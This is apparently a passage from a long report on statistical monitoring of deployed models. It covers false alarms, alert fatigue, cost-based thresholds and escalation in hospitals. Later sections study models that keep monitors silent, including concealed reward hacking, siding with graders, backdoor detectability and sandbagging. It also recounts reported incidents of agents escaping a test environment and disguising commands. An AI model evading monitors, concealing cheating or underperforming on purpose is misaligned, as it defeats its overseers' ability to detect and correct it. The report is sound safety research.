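Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to monitor subgroups of patients separately, because performance can decline in one group while the average stays good. Monitoring more groups produces more false alarms. If a hospital runs 20 independent weekly tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in any week and should expect about ten a year.

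The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted rate among the tests, giving each 0.05%, but this reduces each test's power. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. One of them, e-BH, uses the wealth of betting tests. With 20 monitors and a 10% limit, a monitor that fires alone needs a wealth of 200, but if four fire together, each needs only 50. A change that affects several groups is therefore easier to detect. The limit holds however strongly the monitors depend on one another.

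False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks a single answer repeatedly. If it checks each of 1,000 tokens with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the checks are independent, it will flag 63% of safe answers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the false-alarm risk over a whole sequence, as the probability that a safe sequence triggers the alarm on at least one step.

### A threshold from costs

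A customary false-alarm rate such as 5% takes no account of what the alarm will lead people to do. Let *p* be the probability that the model is really failing, given the alarm and whatever else the operator knows. Acting on a false alarm costs *C*, and acting on a true one averts a loss of *L*, after subtracting the cost of acting. Acting pays on average if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

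Chow's rule for abstaining on single answers is a special case. Suppose a hospital can respond to an alarm in either of two ways:

| Response | Cost if the model is fine | Loss averted if it is failing | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up 100 recent patients | $2,000 | $38,000 | 5% |
| Withdraw the model | $60,000 | $90,000 | 40% |

Following up patients first averts less harm than withdrawing the model at once, because the harm continues until the results are in. The 40% threshold applies when the only alternative to withdrawal is doing nothing. Since the hospital can also follow up patients, it should withdraw the model at once only if *p* is above about 53%, when withdrawal has a higher expected benefit than follow-up.

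Suppose that a harmful change is under way in 1% of weeks, and that a weekly alarm has a power of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the alarm fires, the probability *p* that a harmful change is under way is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 14%. That is easily high enough to justify following up patients, but too low to justify withdrawing the model. For the alarm alone to justify withdrawal, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.7% at the same power.

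If failure means that the error rate has risen from 10% to 25%, finding 17 mistakes among the 100 patients in the follow-up raises *p* to 20%, and finding 18 raises it to 43%. If the costs of withdrawal have not changed, the hospital should withdraw the model at 18 mistakes or more.

Acting on very weak evidence can be justified when the response is very cheap. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a language model drafts replies to customers. A wrong reply that reaches a customer costs $50, and having a senior agent review a correct draft costs $0.42, so review saves money on average whenever the chance of an error is above 0.83%. The paper assumes that 2% of drafts are wrong, so reviewing every draft would be cheaper than reviewing none. A monitor based on one feature of the model's activations cut costs by 99.1%, to about one cent per draft. Adding a cruder monitor with 5% noise lost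 money because the extra reviews would cost about two cents per draft. At an error rate of 20%, the two monitors together were cheaper than the first alone.

Automatic responses to alarms also help only if enough of the alarms are correct. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested the effect of an outside monitor flagging a step in a model's reasoning by inserting a tag that expresses doubt. In Llama-3.1-8B, tagging a sound step spoiled 13% or 23% of correct derivations, depending on the mode of use. Flags improved overall accuracy only if at least 56% or 59% of them were right, and few label-free alarms are that precise when errors are rare.

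### What false alarms do to people

The cost formula treats every alarm separately, but a false alarm can make people less likely to respond to the next one. Hospitals have measured this effect for decades in software that warns doctors about prescriptions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug interactions, and cites earlier studies with rates between 58% and 96%. Clinicians also seem to respond less as the number of alerts grows. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a finding that their acceptance falls by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received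 more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than ten. Busy wards could produce the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence that the alerts caused it.

An override is not necessarily a mistake, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. The alert may be a duplicate, or the doctor may know of an exception. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 cases, but in 650 of those they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, though they may not always have done so.

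Clinicians accept specific alerts more often. They accepted 1,479 of 2,361 (63%) warnings that a patient's genes made certain painkillers risky, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. But acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care, so one department's rate is a poor guide to another's.

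The most important factor is what the alert requires of the doctor. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 flagged prescriptions at a Shanghai hospital. Doctors could ignore a reminder, had to revise the prescription or give a reason after a warning, and could not proceed without a revision after a mandatory alert. Reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and mandatory alerts 97%. The last figure mostly reflects the block itself, and the levels covered different kinds of mistakes, but it is hard to justify issuing 52,146 reminders to stop 517 prescriptions. A single setting can also greatly change the number of alerts. After pharmacists revised the dosage rule for one nasal spray in April 2024, the rule went from flagging between two and four prescriptions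 a month to flagging 3,022 in May.

People who cannot keep up with alarms also change the system so that it raises fewer. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways that security analysts cope. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of revisions to Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. When a rule fires too often, its maintainers add an exclusion, such as an instruction to ignore a certain program. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when no other rule in the collection covered the same method of attack. Of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64% would let an attacker without special privileges escape detection by choosing the right filename.

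These studies concern prescriptions and computer networks. Alarms about a model's performance usually go to a small technical team, and nobody seems to have measured how such teams respond after a year of false alarms. They probably face much the same pressure to add exclusions. Researchers in effect added an exclusion when they put harmless Swahili conversations in a detector's reference data to stop it from flagging Swahili. An operator who does this should record the reason and set a date to review the change.

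### Alarms with known error rates

Many organizations monitor their models with rules of thumb, or not at all. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue that hospitals should replace sporadic manual checks with statistical tests whose error rates are known in advance, so that others can reproduce the results and regulators can judge them.

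The most common rule of thumb in finance treats a population stability index above 0.2 as a significant shift. To calculate the index, analysts sort cases into groups and add up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) across the groups. Solozobov criticizes the 0.2 threshold for having no known error rate. In fact, its error rate depends on the number of cases. With ten equally common groups and a large reference sample, chance alone pushes the index above 0.2 more than a third of the time when there are 50 new cases, and almost never when there are 200.

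Dolin and colleagues argue convincingly for known error rates, but they acknowledge that no setting is best for everyone, because the goals of limiting false alarms, detecting failures quickly, staying within the labeling budget and attending to small subgroups compete. Even a valid label-free test can detect changes that nobody needs to act on, as the kernel test can.

### Alarms tied to a decision

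Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose to raise an alarm only when a change makes the current decision clearly worse than another available one. Their example is a city with two police districts. If calls increase evenly everywhere, the data change but the boundary between the districts is still the best one. If calls move from one neighborhood to another, a different boundary may be better. Their method, RADAR, tests whether

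average cost of the current decision − average cost of the best decision > τ

where both averages refer to current conditions and τ is a tolerance. It has three steps:

1. Infer how the planners weighed their goals, such as short response times against an even workload, by finding the weights that would make their original decision the best one.
2. Use half of the new data to find the best decision under those weights.
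3. Use the other half to test whether the current decision costs more than this alternative by a margin above τ.

Splitting the data matters because an alternative chosen to fit certain data will look too good on the same data.

In one experiment, a shop divides its shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories, and photographs of products stand for demand. The harmless shift changes which clothes people buy but not how much clothing. The harmful one makes another division of the shelves better while hardly changing the cost of the current one. The table shows how often each test fired over 50 repetitions, with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

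| Shift | RADAR | Test for any change in the photographs | Test for a rise in current cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Strong, harmless | 6% | 100% | 6% |
| Moderate, harmful | 38% | 28% | 10% |
| Strong, harmful | 68% | 66% | 4% |

RADAR was hardly better than the general test at detecting the strong harmful shift. Its advantage is that it ignored the harmless one.

Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 to March 2019. A standard change detector was above its threshold at every check, so it was useless for deciding when to redraw the map. RADAR first fired in June 2016. The workload became markedly less even across zones in 2017, and the plan that the city adopted in 2019 reduced the imbalance by 43%. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case and the researchers already knew the outcome.

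The method needs a cost that can be calculated without labels. Police departments record response times and workloads immediately, but the cost of a wrong prediction about a patient depends on the patient's outcome, so a hospital would need labels or an assumption about the distribution shift. The method also needs the right objective. If several sets of weights explain the original decision equally well but lead to opposite conclusions, more data will not show which conclusion is right.

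The alternatives to a deployed model should include using no model. Suppose a new group of patients is so unusual that every available model does badly on them. A test that compared only models would not raise an alarm, because no other model beats the current one, but the doctors might do better on their own.

### Responses by degree

Solozobov leaves it to each organization to decide which level of evidence should lead it to continue, escalate or intervene, and Rao and colleagues report repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on monitoring methods. Following the cost rule, a hospital might arrange its responses from the cheapest to the most expensive:

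| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck | Run the test on the next batch, look for a broken data feed, and ask whether referrals or laboratory tests have changed | The engineer on duty |
| Collect labels | Follow up a random sample of recent patients | The same engineer, from a budget approved in advance |
| Restrict use | Hide the scores for the affected group, or require a doctor to confirm them | The senior doctor on the ward |
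| Fall back | Return to an earlier version or a simple scoring rule | The senior doctor, with the technical team |
| Withdraw | Switch the model off and work without it | The medical director |

The engineer should not need permission for the first two steps, because a week waiting for approval adds to the detection delay. Restricting use is a medical decision, because someone has to judge how patients will fare without the scores. A fallback is safer only if it works on the current patients. An older model may do worse on them than the current one, and if the data feed is broken, a simple rule that uses the same feed will fail too.

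The hospital need not follow the steps in order. If the evidence is strong or the possible harm is severe, it should switch the model off first and investigate afterwards. It could reasonably let the senior doctor on duty suspend the model for a night, but require the medical director's approval to switch it back on, because a short pause usually does less harm than a failing model.

The hospital also has to decide what happens when nobody responds. In the Shanghai system, some disputed prescriptions went to a pharmacist, and if the pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds, the system issued them. That may be reasonable for a nasal spray, but if nobody answers an alarm about a whole model, the decision should pass to someone more senior.

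### What the rules require

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, Articles 72 and 73 have applied since August 2, 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. For the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the obligations begin on December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

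Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to monitor them according to their instructions. If an organization has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system's use. So a hospital, for example, can't rely on the vendor alone to decide when to withdraw a system.

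None of these articles sets a false-alarm rate or a maximum detection delay. In 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping even the requirement for a harmonized monitoring plan, a change the Council of the EU described as offering more flexibility.

Dolin and colleagues say that US FDA guidelines on medical software emphasize statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance, but most registered tools evidently have no plan for it. Banking supervisors require lenders to keep validating their models. Solozobov points out that such rules assume the outcomes are available, but a lender may wait months to learn which borrowers will repay.

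## Models that could keep an alarm silent

Unlike a hospital's risk model, which has no information about the alarm monitoring it, a language model may have been trained on text about such alarms and rewarded for outputs that did not set one off. Here, a model *prefers* silence if its outputs depend on whether they would set off the alarm. A model can meet this definition without having feelings or plans, and training can produce such a model by accident.

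### Which quantities the model influences

| Alarm | What the model influences | What it does not influence |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the inputs | Nothing, unless its answers affect what users send next | The inputs |
| ATC, abstention rate, semantic entropy | Its confidence, and how much its repeated answers vary | The threshold |
| D3M | Its answers and the alternatives to them | The inputs |
| Disagreement with a separately trained model | Its own answer | The other model's answer |
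| Consistency check | Every answer in the comparison | The rule and the choice of questions |
| Unusual activations | Its activations | The detector's formula |
| Panel of judges | The text that the judges read | How the judges work |
| Later label | Its own answer | The label, if the labeler doesn't rely on that answer |

The model that reads company records might clear companies that broke the law. Its confidence and the coherence of its answers aren't independent evidence that it is right, because it produces both. A model from another developer gives an answer that the first model can't change, although both may make the same mistake.

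The model also helped to produce the reference data. If it cleared guilty companies during testing too, its current behavior will match its behavior in the reference data. Even the error estimator of Amoukou and colleagues, which uses only inputs, learned what to flag from mistakes that the model made before release. If none of those mistakes involved clearing a guilty company, the estimator had no examples of that failure to learn from.

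### False alarms and missed failures

Ville's inequality and the conformal guarantees limit how often an alarm fires when nothing has changed. They don't guarantee that it fires when something is wrong, so they still hold for a model that would keep the alarm silent. Conformal p-values, for example, keep false alarms within the limit even if the model completely controls the score.

Detection depends on further assumptions. ATC assumes that the number of correct answers below its threshold stays equal to the number of mistakes above it. Disagreement methods assume that some good alternative model will differ from the monitored one, and consistency checks assume that mistakes cause contradictions. These assumptions are often reasonable for a model that is merely getting worse, but a model that acts to keep the alarm silent may not satisfy any of them.

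The difference matters most when the alarm is quiet. In an earlier example, a harmful change was under way in 1% of weeks, and a weekly alarm had a power of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A quiet week then lowers the probability of a harmful change from 1% to 0.2%. If the model keeps the alarm quiet in every harmful week, the power is zero, and a quiet week raises the probability slightly, to 1.05%, because the alarm goes off only in weeks without a harmful change.

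### Blindness without a motive

An alarm can also miss failures that arise independently of it, such as concept shift or a coherent mistake that several models share. The operator can estimate how often this happens by running the alarm on past failures, and the estimate is useful if future failures resemble past ones. The estimate is much less useful if the model's behavior depends on the alarm, because the failures that the alarm used to catch may disappear, leaving the ones it misses.

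### Training that rewards a quiet monitor

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) recounts an experiment by Ofria with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Ofria tested them in a separate environment and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it.

Hochberg argues that a penalty can do the same to an AI system in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it repeats whatever earned a reward. In his mathematical model, a completed task pays 1, but cheating that the monitor detects pays nothing. The monitor detects open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and concealed cheating with a lower probability *d*ₖ. Cheating costs *k*, and concealing it costs a further *c*. The average payoffs are

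open cheating: 1 − *d*ₒ − *k*

concealed cheating: 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k*

Concealed cheating therefore yields more whenever *d*ₒ − *d*ₖ > *c*. If a task has no honest solution, giving up yields 0, so the penalty stops the cheating only if *d*ₖ > 1 − *c* − *k*.

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, and *k* and *c* are both 0.05. Open cheating then yields 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.70. Giving up would be the better choice only if the monitor detected more than 90% of concealed cheating. If one task in five has no honest solution and the model cheats on all of those, the monitor's flags fall from 18% of tasks to 4% as concealed cheating replaces open cheating. The developer would see the same fall if most of the cheating had stopped.

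The penalty does deter cheating on tasks where the model assigns itself a high chance of success. If honest work reduces the reward by 0.2, it yields 0.8 on a solvable task, compared with 0.70 for concealed cheating. Concealed cheating has the higher expected reward only when the model estimates more than a 12.5% chance that the task is unsolvable.

Nobody has tested these conditions on the training of a language model, and the related evidence is mixed. Hochberg reanalyzed 266 public training runs in which models with 8 or 12 billion parameters were rewarded for passing a visible coding test and penalized when a probe of their activations detected deception. The final probe score was low in 119 runs, but in 75 of those the model's pass rate was at least 10 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set of tests. Applying the same probe to the original model's activations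 for the same text narrowed the 119 low-scoring runs to 67, but 33 of those still had such a gap. Stronger penalties were associated with better behavior overall. Gaps above 30 points occurred in 21 of the 29 runs without a penalty and 13 of the 90 with the strongest penalty. The penalty may well have helped, but a low probe score was still a poor reason to trust a particular model.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that the effect of training a model against a lie detector depends on the detector. By Hochberg's summary, models trained against a weak detector learned to evade it, and more than 85% of their answers were deceptive. A better detector led to honest answers, as did stronger limits on how far training could move the model from its original behavior. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such limits are practical for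 the largest models, which may also need fewer examples to learn evasion.

### Siding with the grader

Training may also teach a model, more generally, to do whatever it believes its grader wants. During testing, such a model behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each, giving each copy a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

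Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it if the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A similar comparison used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, while its choices between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. The increase in siding with the grader was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. These results come from a single run, which included no safety training.

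Højmark and colleagues count a deployment monitor as a kind of grader, but their documents described the grader used in training, so it is an inference that the result applies to a deployed alarm. If it does, reference data have a serious weakness. They may record how the model behaves when it believes a grader wants honesty, and that belief can change after release even if the inputs don't.

### Searching for the answer that judges like

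Judges can come under similar pressure without any training, when a system produces several answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab, who proved that judges' scores can't reveal an error common to all of them, also calculated how far this search can exploit it. Apart from any constant bias, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

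√(2*v* ln *K*)

where *K* is the number of answers and *v* is the variance of the judges' average error. The formula assumes that large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve. If *v* is 1, the limit is 1.7 points with 4 answers, 2.6 with 32 and 3.7 with 1,000. Disagreement between the judges need not rise along with it.

In one test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. They picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The answers came from a very weak model, but the panel still did better than single judges. Afrin and Shihab also used 80 pairs of answers to certify a limit on the overstatement. The limit was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Their limits also don't cover a model that keeps training against the judges,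 because the judges' errors on its answers can grow as it learns.

### Deliberate concealment

In *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of monitoring when the model itself is the adversary. They were concerned about models that seem to behave reasonably while secretly changing their behavior for ulterior reasons. Earlier work looked for unusual inputs, or for unusual answers to ordinary inputs. With a deceptive model, both the inputs and the answers could look normal, so Carranza and colleagues wanted to know whether the model produced its normal answers for the normal reasons. This leads to anomaly detection on activations, but they left open how to define normal behavior inside a network.

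Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when detection is possible even in principle. They studied *backdoors*, hidden changes that make a model behave differently on a secret input called the trigger, and defined a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function *f* that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
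3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can inspect the function completely and, with unlimited computing time, can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. Here *d* is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the available functions can give every possible combination of answers. The defender samples some inputs, learns a new function from the answers, and checks whether it agrees with the given function on the suspicious input. If the backdoor affects few enough inputs, a small sample will probably miss them all, so the new function behaves like the original without the backdoor. Repeating this and taking a majority vote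 makes the decision reliable.

A defender with realistic computing time can detect backdoors if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the general class of polynomial-size circuits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model will find.

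These results concern the worst case, and some backdoors are easier to expose. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can act only through the labels of training examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that defines the triggers. The defender still has to get those examples, including some triggers, and Kaneko's proof gives no method for getting them.

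Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates during training and stops when the signs of training are missing. They note that the analogy is imperfect because the trigger in their game between an attacker and a defender is chosen at random, and the defender could not win otherwise, whereas a deceptive model's occasions for misbehaving are not randomly chosen. A defense that learns a cleaner copy of the model is also suspect, since a similar learning process produced the deception. On the other hand, a developer has the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defenses that examine how the model arrived at an answer, but they have few examples. The best is for decision trees, where the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up.

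### What developers have observed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Hochberg's account of the investigations, the agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would audit their records, and disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI saw no attempt that affected the logs its own monitors use. The agents discussed the tampering openly in their written reasoning, and there is no evidence that training against a monitor caused it.

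Højmark and colleagues collect further cases from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one might look suspicious. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned it. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview assessment, reports that the model showed internal signs of concealment while breaking rules when its written reasoning showed none, and that Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals.

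Newer models also remark more often that they may be in a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Concealment within a single task is therefore well documented. None of these reports describes a deployed model that kept an alarm silent for months, but this is only mildly reassuring because a model that succeeded would not appear in them.

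### Keeping the alarm out of training

If a signal never affects training, training can't reward the model for keeping that signal quiet. According to Hochberg, OpenAI keeps its misalignment monitors from affecting training by leaving the rewards of flagged samples unchanged. The developer then gives up an easy correction. Hochberg cites an experiment in which, early in training, a model penalized for detected cheating was more capable than one trained without the penalty.

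The developer can instead repair the task that rewarded cheating, so that concealment gains nothing, or reward the model for reporting that a task is unsolvable. Repairs fix only the flaws that someone has found. Rewarding reports can lead the model to report solvable tasks as unsolvable, so someone has to check a sample of them. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network, honest reports often failed to replace concealed cheating unless the rewards for reporting began before the penalty.

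OpenAI accidentally let some of its graders see the written reasoning of models in training. Its measure of how well monitors can use that reasoning stayed fairly constant. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research calls this moderately strong evidence that the mistake did no important damage to monitoring.

Developers also have to avoid using the alarm to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer makes ten versions, all with the same fault, and releases one that doesn't set off the alarm. If the alarm detects the fault 80% of the time, independently for each version, the chance that at least one version doesn't set it off is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

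A monitor that was kept out of both can test whether a fix worked. In the cheating example, the training monitor flagged 4% of tasks after the penalty. A separate monitor that detects 60% of concealed cheating would flag 12%, and the difference suggests that the cheating has continued. The comparison fails if the model conceals its cheating equally well from both monitors. It can also mislead if the monitors' error rates differ for other reasons, so the developer has to calibrate them on checked examples.

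### Choosing checks after the output

A model can adapt to checks it can predict. Suppose it gives 20 bad answers a day, and a follow-up check would expose any of them. If the operator always checks the same tenth of the topics, all 20 may fall outside those topics every day. If the operator instead checks a random tenth of the answers, chosen after the model has given them, the chance that all 20 go unchecked is about 12% (0.9²⁰) on the first day and about 1.5% over two days.

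For a consistency check, the operator would save the model's answer about a company and only then draw related questions at random, so the model can't tailor its first answer to them. A false account that is consistent throughout would still pass. The extra questions cost money, and the operator must either delay each answer until the check is complete or accept that some bad answers will do harm first.

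### Auditing a random sample

An audit with real labels depends least on the model's cooperation. The operator draws outputs at random after the model has produced them, and someone finds the correct answer for each. If a share *p* of outputs has a fault, the chance that *n* audits all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To keep this at or below 5%, the operator needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

If a fault affects 1% of outputs, 299 audits have a 95% chance of including at least one case (2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). The number of audits needed is roughly 3/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of outputs with the fault. The table uses the lawyer's price of $150 per answer from the abstention example.

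| Share of outputs with the fault | Audits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $4,350 |
| 1% | 299 | $44,850 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $449,250 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $4.5 million |

If 299 audits find nothing, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects less than about 1% of outputs. This assumes that the auditor recognizes every fault. If the auditor notices only half of them, the same claim requires 598 audits. The auditor also has to read the original records, because the model controls what its summary includes.

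Audits of this size can find habitual misbehavior but are likely to miss rare acts. Catching a model that misbehaves in one output in a million would require about three million audits. The operator can partly compensate by sampling more heavily where a wrong answer would do the most damage. If 299 audits cover only the largest companies, they can reveal a fault in 1% of those answers, but they provide no evidence about the rest.

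### When no labels can be had

Even without labels, the operator can prove that some failures occurred, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. A test of the inputs still shows when new kinds of cases arrive. The operator can also mix in tasks with known answers. Good results on these tasks are reassuring only if the model can't distinguish them from real work, which is harder to assume as models get better at recognizing tests.

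The operator then learns almost nothing from a silent alarm, so safety has to come from limiting the harm a wrong output can cause. For example, the company-records model could suggest which files lawyers should read first, but it would not be allowed to clear a company.
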